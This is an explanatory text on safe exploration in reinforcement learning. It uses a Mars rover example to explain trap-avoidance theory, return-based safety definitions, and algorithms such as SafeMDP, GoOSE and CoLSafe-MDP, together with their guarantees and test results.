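*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves sublinear regret outside MDPs for a form of posterior sampling, assuming the agent can recover from its mistakes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that without this assumption, even an agent that knows the environment can have linear regret if it discounts the future. Suppose the pit gives a reward of 1 on the first step after the fall and nothing afterwards, and the rover weights a reward $k$ steps ahead by $0.8^k$. From state 3, falling is worth $1+0.8=1.8$, and driving the loop is worth $1/(1-0.8^4)\approx 1.69$. The best discounted policy therefore drives into the pit, and its regret then grows by 1/4 per step.

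Guarantees on γ-regret, described earlier, hold even when the agent is in Hell. Plaut and colleagues see such standards of comparison as another way of assuming that errors are recoverable, and consider them unsuitable where some errors are permanent.

Prior knowledge resolves the dilemma only if it is reliable. An agent that is 90% sure that action 1 leads to Heaven should take that action, but its regret is still $T$ if it is wrong. A mentor who knows the right action can resolve the dilemma with one answer.

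### Why eventual optimality requires trying the traps

One might hope to avoid traps by asking for less than low regret. *Asymptotic optimality* requires only that the agent eventually act as well as possible from wherever it is. Let $V^\pi_\mu(h_t)$ be the expected discounted future reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ after the history $h_t$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $V^*_\mu(h_t)$ be the best achievable value. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) defines a strong version, in which

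$$V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^\pi_\mu(h_t)\to 0,$$

and a weak version, in which only the average of this gap over time goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent may make infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time. An agent in Hell satisfies both definitions.

In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. The result requires the agent's horizon to be bounded. These environments need not be MDPs, and their rules may change over time. A year later, the same researchers proved that agents with this property are in danger.

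In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) call an event accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps encountering a recognisable situation in which some fixed course of action would cause the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$. They prove that, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, with probability one, every event either happens or stops being accessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, "incapacitated".

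The rover example shows how the proof works. The rover has two routes home from state 3, and on one of them it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of sliding into the pit.

1. Suppose the rover takes the risky route exactly 50 times and then never again, although it keeps returning to state 3.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves the same until the rover takes that route for the 51st time, after which every reward is 1 forever. A program can simulate this environment, so the guarantee has to cover it.
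3. The rover's observations are the same in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. In the imaginary one, taking the risky route would have a value of 1, while the rover's actual policy stays well below that. The gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee.
4. The same argument applies to any number in place of 50. The rover therefore takes the risky route infinitely often, and its chance of surviving $n$ trips, $0.999^n$, goes to zero.

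Step 3 requires the No Heaven Assumption, the assumption that no agent can keep earning near-maximal rewards forever in the true environment. If the rover already earned almost 1 at every step, it would have almost nothing to gain from exploring. The researchers say that all the asymptotically optimal agents they know of try everything even when the assumption fails. For weakly optimal agents, they prove a similar theorem about dangers that the agent keeps encountering for a positive share of its time.

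The theorem also explains the drawback of the schedule described earlier, in which the rover makes the pit move with probability $1/n^2$ on its $n$th visit. The rover survives only if it never makes the move, which happens half of the time, so it would also miss a deposit in state 4 half of the time. With probability $1/n$, it would always make the move eventually, but with a pit in state 4, its chance of surviving 1,000 visits would be 1 in 1,000.

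Cohen and colleagues tested three asymptotically optimal agents in a ten-by-ten grid where each cell held a trap with probability 0.2. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The agents planned only six steps ahead. Each agent initially assigned a 25% probability to an unseen cell being a trap, but kept exploring until it fell into one. The results are averages over 20 runs.

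### How far the theorem reaches

The word "incapacitated" can make the theorem sound worse than it is. If engineers fence off the pit before the rover falls in, destruction is no longer accessible and the theorem holds, even though the rover has lost nothing. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the word does not suit a chess program that cannot destroy itself, but they argue that it suits a person or an autopilot, because an agent in the real world that cannot destroy itself must have lost most of its abilities.

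The proof also depends on how broad the guarantee is, since the imaginary environment changes its rules after the 51st try. In the comments on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a post about the paper by one of its writers, a reader objected that the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, so a real agent need not explore so exhaustively. The writer replied that under more realistic uncertainty, an agent must still choose between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction.

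If the designer assumes that the environment's rules never change, the proof no longer requires the rover to repeat a route whose risk it has measured. But the rover must still try the move to state 4 at least once, because the proof needs only two unchanging maps, one with a pit and one with a deposit, to require that move. Narrowing the class of environments therefore limits repeated risks but not first ones. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves that optimistic agents eventually become optimal in some narrower classes, including finite ones. An optimistic rover that considered only these two maps would drive into the pit if there were one.

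A Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected reward under its prior beliefs, can decide that further exploration is not worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. With probability 1/2, action 1 never gives a reward; otherwise, it starts giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that it will ever give one falls to 1/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops exploring.

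The rover could reason in the same way about state 4. If it cares about its long-run average reward, it should make the move when the probability of a deposit is above 1/4, because the loop's gain is 1/4. But its estimate of that probability depends on its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) studies AIXI, an idealised Bayes-optimal agent that considers all computable environments. For any computable policy, there is a bad prior that makes AIXI follow it as long as the expected rewards do not fall too close to zero, and AIXI never explores enough to lose this bias. A Bayes-optimal agent can therefore be cautious, but its safety depends on its prior.

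### Meanings of "ergodic"

Researchers often rule out traps by assuming that the environment is "ergodic". The word has the two senses for MDPs given earlier, and *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) also defines it for Markov chains and for rewards. The table applies each sense to the rover's loop without the pit.

| What is "ergodic" | Requirement | Does the loop (states 0 to 3) qualify? |
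|---|---|---|
| An MDP, in Moldovan and Abbeel and in Cohen and colleagues | Some policy leads from any state to any other | Yes |
| An MDP, in Bartlett and Tewari and in Baumann and colleagues | Every fixed policy keeps returning to all states | No, because the rover may shuttle between 0 and 1 |
| A Markov chain, in Baumann and colleagues | Under the given policy, every state can be reached from every other, and visits do not follow a fixed cycle | No, because the rover returns to each state every four steps |
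| A reward process, in Baumann and colleagues | One run's average over time equals the average over many runs at any single moment | Yes if the starting state is random among the four, no if it is always 0 |

The last sense concerns rewards and matters for agents that might break. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per step. A direct route takes 10 steps but has a 1% chance per trip of destroying the robot, and a safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average, and the safe one earns 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route lasts 100 trips on average and collects about 8,900 points. A robot that always takes the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip.

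Rewards can be non-ergodic even when there is no trap. In another of their examples, a player bets on repeated coin tosses, gaining 50% of the stake on heads and losing 40% on tails. A player who always bets everything gains 5% per toss on average. But one win and one loss multiply their wealth by $1.5\times 0.6=0.9$, so almost every player ends up with close to nothing, although no single toss is irreversible. So even if an agent can always get back to earlier states, the average reward may not describe what a single agent will experience.

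### Safety as the ability to return

Moldovan and Abbeel use "ergodic" in the first sense and base their definition of safety on it. Their agent has a belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over possible transition probabilities and rewards. The belief may link different states, so that seeing one steep slope makes the agent expect similar slopes to be steep. Safe exploration usually depends on such links, since the agent has to learn about a dangerous move without making it.

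The agent starts at a home state $s_0$ and follows an exploration policy $\pi_o$ until the experimenters recall it at a random time $T$. It then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is some $\pi_r$ with

$$\mathbb E_\beta\,\mathbb E^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\,\mathbb E^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}\big[B_{s_0}\big]\Big]\;\ge\;\delta .$$

Here $P$ is a set of transition probabilities drawn from the belief, $S_T$ is the agent's state when it is recalled, and $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent ever gets home and 0 otherwise. The left side is the overall probability of getting home. A higher $\delta$ means more safety here, whereas in the earlier confidence intervals $\delta$ was a probability of error.

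Suppose state 0 is home, the rover has a 1-in-1,000 chance of recall at every step, and it takes the risky route once per lap of four steps. Each lap then has a 0.1% chance of a slide and about a 0.4% chance of a recall, so the slide comes first about one time in five. The policy is therefore safe at level 0.8 but not at 0.9. If the rover takes the risky route on only one lap in ten, the level rises to about 0.976. The same move appears in both policies, so neither the move nor the state is safe or unsafe in itself. This is why Moldovan and Abbeel define safety for policies rather than for lists of states.

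The definition requires one return policy to work across the agent's whole belief. They also reject two weaker definitions, one of which would require only that a way home exist in each possible environment. Suppose the only way back is either up or left, with equal probability, and the agent cannot tell which. A way home exists in both cases, so the weaker definition would be met even though the agent does not know which way to go.

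The other weaker definition would use the average of the possible environments. Suppose a ramp home is either permanently passable or permanently impassable, and the agent believes it is passable with probability 0.8. In the average model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, so an agent that keeps trying eventually gets home with probability 1. In reality, if the first attempt fails, all later ones will too, so the probability of getting home is only 0.8.

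### Computing a safe policy

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for it would also solve many problems that have no known efficient method. Their proof starts from one of these, 3SAT. Given a list of clauses such as "$U_1$ or not $U_2$ or $U_5$", the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

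The construction turns each clause of a 3SAT formula into a stretch of the road home with three parallel gates. A gate opens only if its part of the clause is true, and the agent considers all assignments of truth values to the variables equally likely. The agent has some chance of getting home exactly when at least one assignment opens a gate on every stretch, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is the 3SAT problem. With 20 variables and a single satisfying assignment, that chance is about one in a million, so the construction concerns safety levels far below any that a designer would choose.

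To get a workable method, Moldovan and Abbeel replace the exact condition with a stricter one. They plan in the average model but subtract a penalty for uncertainty:

$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb E_\beta\Big[\min\big(0,\;P(s'\mid s,a)-\bar p(s'\mid s,a)\big)\Big],$$

where $\bar p$ is the average transition probability under the belief. They prove that the resulting estimate never exceeds the true probability of getting home. For the ramp, the penalty per attempt is $-2\times 0.8\times 0.2=-0.32$. The estimated chance $v$ of getting home satisfies $v=0.8+0.2v-0.32$, so $v=0.6$. The true chance is 0.8, so the method doubles the probability of failure from 0.2 to 0.4.

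At each step the agent does the following.

1. It updates its belief with what it has just seen.
2. It computes the best return policy and a lower bound on the chance of getting home from every state.
3. It finds the exploration policy with the highest reward plus exploration bonus, among those for which the bound on safety is at least $\delta$.
4. It takes one action and plans again.

Steps 2 and 3 are standard planning problems that linear programming can solve. The method works with any exploration rule that adds bonuses to rewards, including R-max. Step 3 usually produces a randomised policy, which sometimes made the agent wander aimlessly in the paper's experiments, so the agent takes the safest of the actions the policy proposes.

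Each time the published algorithm plans, it treats the agent's current state as home, the state the agent must be able to return to. The safety level therefore applies to each plan separately, so a level of 0.98 does not mean a 98% chance of avoiding every trap over thousands of steps.

### Grid worlds and Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel first tested the method in 2012 on grids where each square has a random height from 1 to 5. The agent can go down any drop but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares next to it. A version of R-max with a bonus for uncovering unseen squares soon moved into hollows it could not climb out of. The safe explorer avoided moves with no known way back, and sometimes judged a move safe later, after seeing more of the map.

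On randomly generated grids, the safe explorer uncovered a larger share of the squares than the unsafe explorers did, because an agent that gets stuck stops exploring. The comparison used 1,000 trials on the smallest grids (10 by 10) and 20 on the largest (40 by 40).

The second experiment simulated a rover on a real patch of Mars, 2 km by 1 km, using height data from an orbiting camera. Each state was a square of 20 by 20 metres. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but up slopes of no more than 5 degrees, and it measured nearby heights more accurately than distant ones. Each simulation lasted 15,000 steps, with $\gamma=0.999$, so the average recall comes after 1,000 steps. Information gained is the reduction in the height map's entropy, a measure of the rover's uncertainty about the terrain.

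| Safety level | Information gained | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. The rover at level 0.98 gained 2.4 times as much information as the unconstrained one, and the rover at 0.70 gained eleven times as much. A rover that used the average model without the penalty did as badly as the unconstrained one, even at level 0.98. A level of 1.0 was impossible, presumably because the height data left some doubt about every slope. The results come from a single area, so they do not establish how often a rover at level 0.70 would get stranded elsewhere.

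### Two cases that the definition gets wrong

The ability to return is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding harm. If home is the rover's landing site, site 6, and the rover can stay there, the only policy that is safe at level 1 is to stay forever, even though leaving does no harm. The designers could make state 0 the home state instead, but they would have to know that moving from 6 to 0 is harmless.

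A rover that must be able to return can lose much more than the use of one landing site. If a one-way door led from the loop to a region with a gain of 1/2, the rover would lose 1/4 of a unit per step forever by not going through it. Heaven has no exit either, so at a high safety level, an agent that could wait at the fork would have to stay there even if it knew which action led to Heaven.

The definition also permits damage that does not prevent a return. Suppose state 2 is hot enough to crack the rover's camera. The rover can drive through it and get home every time, so the policy is perfectly safe by the definition. Methods that use data to learn which moves an agent can undo have the same weakness if they measure only reversibility.

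The designers could include the camera's condition in the description of the state. A rover with a cracked camera could then never return to the home state, which includes a working camera, so the definition would forbid state 2. But if the description also included the odometer reading, the rover could never return home after any move, and every journey would count as unsafe. The designers therefore have to decide which changes matter before the definition is useful.

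Moldovan and Abbeel list other constraints that their framework supports but do not test them. One limits the probability of leaving a set of states and actions that the designer considers safe. It would allow the one-way door and forbid the hot state if the designer had classified both correctly. Another requires the expected total reward to exceed a threshold, which helps only if the rewards reflect the damage. A designer can also combine constraints. Turchetta and colleagues' algorithm, SafeMDP, requires both a safety value above a threshold and a safe way back, so it would keep the rover out of the hot state but would also keep it from using the harmless door.

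## Expanding a region already known to be safe

The rover cannot visit a state to check whether the state's safety value is above SafeMDP's threshold, because entering an unsafe state may end the mission. It has to infer the value from measurements at other states, which works only if safety values don't change abruptly between nearby states.

For this section, suppose that states 0 to 3 lie one unit apart on a line, and that the safety value $g$ measures the firmness of the ground. The rover's wheels sink where $g$ is below 0. The true values are 1.5, 1.3, 1.2 and 1.2, but the rover knows only that state 0 is safe. It can park there and take readings.

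### Certifying a state from a distance

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm on which SafeMDP builds. The designer gives SafeOpt a safe seed, which is a set of options known to be safe from the start, and a threshold $h$. The designer also supplies a Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that the safety value can change per unit of distance:

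$$|g(s)-g(s')|\le L\,d(s,s').$$

If the rover is confident that $g(s')$ is at least $\ell(s')$, then every state $s$ with

$$\ell(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h$$

must be safe, even if the rover has never been near it. With $h=0$ and $L=0.5$, a lower bound of 1.2 at state 0 guarantees at least 0.7 at state 1 and 0.2 at state 2, so it certifies both. At state 3 it guarantees only −0.3, which proves nothing.

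The lower bounds come from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel $k(s,s')$ sets how strongly the values at two places go together. After noisy readings $y$ at some states, the prediction for any state $s$ has mean and variance

$$\mu(s)=\mathbf k(s)^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad v(s)=k(s,s)-\mathbf k(s)^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathbf k(s),$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between the states with readings, $\mathbf k(s)$ holds those between $s$ and these states, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The bounds lie a chosen number of standard deviations below and above the mean. Suppose that the rover uses the kernel $e^{-d^2/8}$, which lets correlations fade over a few units, and a sensor with $\sigma=0.1$. One reading of 1.51 at state 0 then gives a mean of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Three standard deviations below the mean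 is the bound of 1.2 used above.

SafeOpt was designed for problems where the learner can try an option without having to travel to it, such as choosing the next pattern of electrical stimulation for a patient with a spinal cord injury. After a reading at state 0, it could try state 2 immediately. It picks the most uncertain certified option among those that either might be the best or would certify something new if they gave a high reading. Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe option and, after a bounded number of readings, finds one within $\varepsilon$ of the best that can be certified starting from the seed. The guarantee does not cover better options that may exist but cannot be certified from the seed.

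### Admitting only states with a way back

A rover has to drive to state 2, and once there it can only go on to state 3. In 2016 Turchetta and colleagues therefore added two conditions about travel. For a set $S$ of states known to be safe, and a known move function $f(s,a)$ that gives the state where action $a$ leads, they define

$$R^{\text{safe}}_\varepsilon(S)=S\cup\{s:\ g(s')-\varepsilon-L\,d(s,s')\ge h\ \text{for some } s'\in S\},$$
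$$R^{\text{reach}}(S)=S\cup\{s:\ s=f(s',a)\ \text{for some } s'\in S \text{ and some } a\},$$
$$R^{\text{ret}}(S,\bar S)=\bar S\cup\{s\in S:\ f(s,a)\in\bar S\ \text{for some } a\}.$$

The safe operator adds the states that the rover could certify if it knew $g$ on $S$ to within $\varepsilon$. The reachable operator adds the states one move away. The returnable operator adds the states in $S$ from which one move leads into $\bar S$, and repeating it until nothing changes gives $\bar R^{\text{ret}}(S,\bar S)$, the states with a route of any length into $\bar S$ that stays inside $S$ on the way. A state may join the region only if it passes all three tests:

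$$R_\varepsilon(S)=R^{\text{safe}}_\varepsilon(S)\cap R^{\text{reach}}(S)\cap\bar R^{\text{ret}}\big(R^{\text{safe}}_\varepsilon(S),S\big).$$

Repeating this from the seed $S_0$ until nothing changes gives $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$, the largest region that any algorithm with accuracy $\varepsilon$ can certify without visiting an unsafe state.

SafeMDP works towards that region with the bounds $\ell_t$ and $u_t$ in place of the unknown $g$. In each round it does the following.

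1. It certifies every state that some admitted state's lower bound proves safe.
2. From the certified states, it admits those that are one move from the admitted region and have a way back to it through certified states.
3. It lists the expanders, the admitted states where a reading as high as $u_t$ would certify a new state.
4. It picks the expander with the widest interval $u_t-\ell_t$ as its target.
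5. The rover takes the shortest path to the target through certified states, takes a reading there, and updates the Gaussian process.

The algorithm stops when no expanders are left or when all their intervals are narrower than $\varepsilon$. New bounds can only tighten the old ones, so a state certified as safe stays certified.

The rover starts with state 0 as its seed. After the reading of 1.51, both 0 and 1 are expanders, because an optimistic value at either could certify state 3. The interval is 0.6 wide at state 0 and 2.9 wide at state 1, so the rover drives to state 1. Suppose its first reading there is low.

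| Lower bound | Newly certified | Newly admitted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 at state 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 is two moves away |
| 0.9 at state 1 | none, since 3 gets −0.1 | none | 2 leads only to 3 |
| 1.1 at state 1 | 3, with 0.1 | 2 | the way back 2→3→0 is certified |
| next round, same bounds | none | 3 | 3 is now one move away |

In the second row, state 2 is certainly firm enough and the rover can drive there, but it stays out because no return route has been certified yet. A few more readings at state 1 raise the bound there from 0.9 to 1.1, which certifies the route back from state 2 before the rover has seen any of it.

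Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the rover never visits a state below the threshold and, after at most $t^*$ readings, has admitted all of $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$ and nothing outside $\bar R_0(S_0)$. The number $t^*$ is the smallest that satisfies

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}\gamma_{t^*}}\ge\frac{C\,|\bar R_0(S_0)|}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $C$ depends only on the noise, and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ readings can give about $g$. The proof separates safety from travel, so the algorithm avoids the large optimisation problem that Moldovan and Abbeel's method solves at every step. The theorem bounds the number of readings, while the drives between them may be long.

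The width of the intervals is $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations on each side, with

$$\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $B$ limits how rough $g$ can be. Even if $\gamma_t$ were only 1, the margin at the hundredth reading with $\delta=0.1$ would be more than 300 standard deviations. The rover's sensor would then need about 85,000 readings at one state to bring the margin down to 0.3, which one reading achieved above with three standard deviations. Nobody runs the algorithm this way. In their experiments the researchers fixed $\beta_t$ at 2, a margin of about 1.4 standard deviations. If the Gaussian process is right, a state's true value lies below such a bound about 8% of the time. The researchers say that this choice aims at safety in each round and does not cover all rounds together.

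### Learning only what the task needs

SafeMDP explores every state that it can certify as safe, including those that are useless for the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) introduced SNO-MDP, an algorithm that also pursues reward. It first expands the safe region much as SafeMDP does, then collects reward inside it, using optimistic estimates for rewards it has not measured well. This optimism does not compromise safety because the agent plans only over states already certified as safe.

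SNO-MDP keeps a pessimistic safe set, which is SafeMDP's admitted region, and an optimistic one. The optimistic set is built the same way, but with upper bounds instead of lower ones, so it contains every state that the rover might still certify. A state $s$ passes its safety test if $u_t(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h$ for some state $s'$ already in the set. Some states that fail this test might be safe. For example, if the firmness at state 3 were at most 0.4, a state one unit further on could have a firmness of up to 0.9, but certifying it from state 3 would take a lower bound of at least 0.5 there. The test gives 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the optimistic set leaves that state out unless another state's upper bound qualifies it.

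The agent uses the gap between the two sets to decide when to stop exploring. SNO-MDP plans in an imaginary environment made of the optimistic set, where uncertified states give the highest plausible reward and admitted states give the lowest. If the best policy in that environment never leaves the admitted region, more safety readings cannot lead to more reward, and the agent moves on to collecting reward. Suppose that the loop gives at least 0.22 per step on average, and that the rover could collect at most 0.2 per step by staying at the only uncertified site. The rover then has no reason to find out whether that site is safe. If the site's upper bound were 0.3, the rover would keep exploring. Wachi and Sui also offer a version that weights each uncertified state by the probability that it is safe. That version has the same safety guarantee but no guarantee about reward.

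With high probability, on all but $t^*$ steps, SNO-MDP's policy performs nearly as well as the best policy inside the region that the agent can certify as safe from its seed. However, $t^*$ grows with the diameter of the whole MDP, which is infinite on any map with a pit that the rover cannot leave. The bound is useful only when restricted to the region where the rover drives.

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduces GoOSE, an algorithm that wraps around any exploration method that ignores safety. The exploration method proposes a target from the optimistic set. If the target is also in the pessimistic set, the agent goes there. Otherwise, GoOSE takes measurements to learn whether the target is safe, until it can add the target to the pessimistic set or rule it out at accuracy $\varepsilon$. If GoOSE rules the target out, the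 exploration method has to propose another.

To choose a reading, GoOSE ranks the uncertified states by a heuristic, such as the length of the shortest optimistic path from each to the target. It finds the highest-ranked states whose safety a reading in the admitted region could settle. Among the readings that might do so, it takes the one with the most uncertain result. The safety guarantee and the worst-case number of readings hold for any heuristic, and that number is about the same as for full exploration. A good heuristic reduces the number of readings only in practice. With a constant heuristic, GoOSE chooses its readings much as SafeMDP does.

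Before taking another reading, GoOSE also repeats the admission test until it admits no more states. With the bound of 1.1 at state 1, it admits states 2 and 3 in the same round. On a chain of $m$ states where each state's bound already proves the next one safe, GoOSE needs one round and SafeMDP needs $m-1$.

### Moves with uncertain results

A single slip can make a planned way back useless. Safe Stochastic Explorer, the method by Shinde and colleagues for moves with known probabilities, replaces the test for a way back. Let $S$ be the region already admitted, $I$ the states that the bounds certify as harmless, and $T(x,a)$ the random state that follows action $a$ in state $x$. One pass adds states to $S$ by the rule

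$$r(S,I)=S\cup\{x\in I:\ \Pr[T(x,a)\in S]>0\ \text{and}\ \Pr[T(x,a)\in I]=1\ \text{for some } a\}.$$

The agent must have some chance of getting closer to home and no chance of landing outside $I$. The algorithm applies this condition repeatedly until nothing changes, then replaces $I$ with the result and starts again.

Suppose that the rover has admitted states 0 and 1, and that the pit has a firm floor, so $I$ contains states 0 to 4. The move from 3 to 0 succeeds with probability 0.999; otherwise the rover slides into the pit. The first run keeps state 3, because the slide ends on harmless ground, and state 2, because it leads to 3, but drops the pit, which has no way out. In the second run $I$ no longer contains the pit, so state 3 fails the test, and then state 2 does too. The rover stays between 0 and 1 forever, however small the chance of a slide. If the wheels sometimes spun and left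 the rover in place instead, state 3 would pass, since the rover would get home after enough tries. Moldovan and Abbeel's definition, by contrast, lets the designer accept a small chance of not getting home.

The method likewise lets the agent aim for a new state only if every state where the move could end has passed the test for a way back.

In 2026 Shinde and colleagues tested the method in eight simulated worlds with craters and similar hazards. Each move went where the robot intended with probability 0.35 and otherwise ended on one of two neighbouring diagonals. In all 80 trials the robot reached its goal without breaking the safety limit. A version of GoOSE that could check its next step and plan again, but ignored the randomness, reached the goal in 35% of trials and broke the limit in the other 65%. With no violations in 80 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the method's true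 violation rate is about 4%.

For robots that move in continuous space, the researchers dropped the requirement that the robot be able to return, because tracking sets of returnable states takes too much computation. The robot then has no guarantee against getting stuck. In 425 runs per method, this version reached the goal 70% of the time and broke the limit 7% of the time, while the GoOSE version reached the goal 42% of the time and broke the limit 50% of the time. Letting the margin shrink whenever the robot ran out of targets raised successes to 88% and violations to 10%.

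### Faster estimates

The time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replaced the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby readings. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, stores running totals for every state. A new reading changes only the totals of states within a distance $\lambda$, so the update time does not grow with the number of readings.

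With weights of 1 inside the distance $\lambda$ and 0 outside it, a state with $n$ readings nearby has the margin

$$L\lambda+\frac{\sigma\sqrt{1+n}}{n}\sqrt{2\ln\!\Big(\frac{2S\sqrt{1+n}}{\delta}\Big)},$$

where $S$ is the number of states. The term $L\lambda$ is there because the readings come from other places, where the value may differ by that much. The other term shrinks with more data. The guarantee requires only the Lipschitz constant, the noise level and a safe seed, and not the extra bound on roughness that the methods based on Gaussian processes need.

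CoLSafe-MDP explores until every admitted state reaches the chosen margin. Murali and colleagues bound the number of steps in this phase by the number of states, times the readings each state needs, times the longest trip inside the admitted region. On the rover's seven-state map, with $L=0.5$, $\lambda=1$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, each state needs 15 readings to bring its margin down to 0.6. If the longest trip is 3 steps, the phase takes at most $3\times7\times15=315$ steps. Unlike SNO-MDP's diameter, the longest trip is finite even if the map has a pit.

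The term $L\lambda$ weakens the guarantee about reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the final policy comes within $2\bar\beta/(1-0.99)$ of the best one in the safe region, where $\bar\beta$ is the chosen margin and must exceed $L\lambda$. For the rover, this gap is more than 100 units. A rover that earns 1 at every step collects only 100 units in total, so the guarantee is vacuous. At $L=0.08$, the value in the paper's experiments, the gap could still be 16 units out of 100. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the gap, but then each reading applies to fewer states.

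### Tests on Mars terrain

Researchers have tested most of these algorithms on height data from a camera orbiting Mars. In 2016 Turchetta and colleagues used an area of 120 by 70 metres, with states one metre across, compared with 20 metres for Moldovan and Abbeel. Their simulated rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the threshold at 25. Over a one-metre step, this margin allows for height errors of about 11 cm. One corner of the area has a hill too steep to climb, and another has a crater the rover cannot leave.

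SafeMDP ran for 525 rounds, explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach, and attempted no unsafe move. Without the check that it could return, the rover soon got stuck. Without the safety test, it drove over the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move, because the map of moves treats Mars as flat. Random exploration also ended in an unsafe move. A version without expanders was safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of rounds. The run covered one area and used a narrow margin of 1.4 standard deviations, so it is better evidence for the algorithm's design than for any particular failure rate.

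In 2019, Turchetta and colleagues tested GoOSE more broadly, on 64 scenarios that each required finding a safe path between two points. The scenarios used maps of 16 places on Mars, with 10-metre cells and 100 to 150 cells per side. GoOSE found its first path with 30% of the readings that SafeMDP needed, 13% of the travel cost and 38% of the computing time per round. SafeExpOpt-MDP, an algorithm from 2018, needed 38% of the readings and only 0.7% of the travel cost, but it took five times as long per round and is not guaranteed to find a path if one exists.

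Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP on a 40-by-40 grid of cells around a crater. Cells with slopes above 29 degrees, about one in six, counted as unsafe.

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Violations while exploring | 0 | 1 |
| Violations while collecting reward | 0 | 0 |
| Certified states, as reported | 1,979 | 674 |
| Time to explore | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
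| Time to collect reward | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Mean reward of the final policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |

The 1,979 safe states reported for CoLSafe-MDP cannot all be different cells, since the grid has only 1,600 cells and about 1,330 of them are safe. The paper's claim that CoLSafe-MDP finds nearly three times as many safe states as SNO-MDP therefore needs a correction or an explanation. If SNO-MDP's 674 counts different cells, it covers about half of the safe ones. This lower coverage is partly intended, because SNO-MDP stops early to avoid exploring useless cells.

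The speed advantage, about 14-fold during exploration and 2-fold afterwards, is more believable because it follows from the constant-time updates. However, CoLSafe-MDP needs more readings, as its designers acknowledge, because its wider margins make it slower to certify new states. On a real rover, a reading that requires a drive may take far longer than the arithmetic.

### What goes wrong when an assumption fails

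**Known moves.** Suppose an unmapped rockfall blocks the road from state 3 to state 0. The rover adds state 2 to its safe set because it expects to return by 2→3→0, drives to 3, and finds that its only way out leads into the pit. Every state it visited was firm enough, so the safety readings gave no warning. The Mars tests avoid this problem by treating every move as possible and using the steepness of each move as its safety value. That works if the safety value marks impossible moves as dangerous. It doesn't cover a hidden rockfall or a motor failure, and systems whose dynamics the agent must learn need the backup policies in the next section.

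The theorems assume that every state in the seed is safe, and the algorithms cannot remove a state from the seed. GoOSE starts each seed state with a lower bound of 0 and replaces it only with a higher one. If state 0 were too soft, with a firmness of −0.4, readings of −0.4 would leave its lower bound at 0, and the rover would keep treating the state as safe. SafeMDP and CoLSafe-MDP instead intersect each new interval with the old ones. The seed's interval from 0 upwards does not overlap a measured interval from −0.7 to −0.1, so the intersection is empty and the lower bound becomes undefined. An engineer could use the empty interval as an alarm, but the rover would already be on the soft ground.

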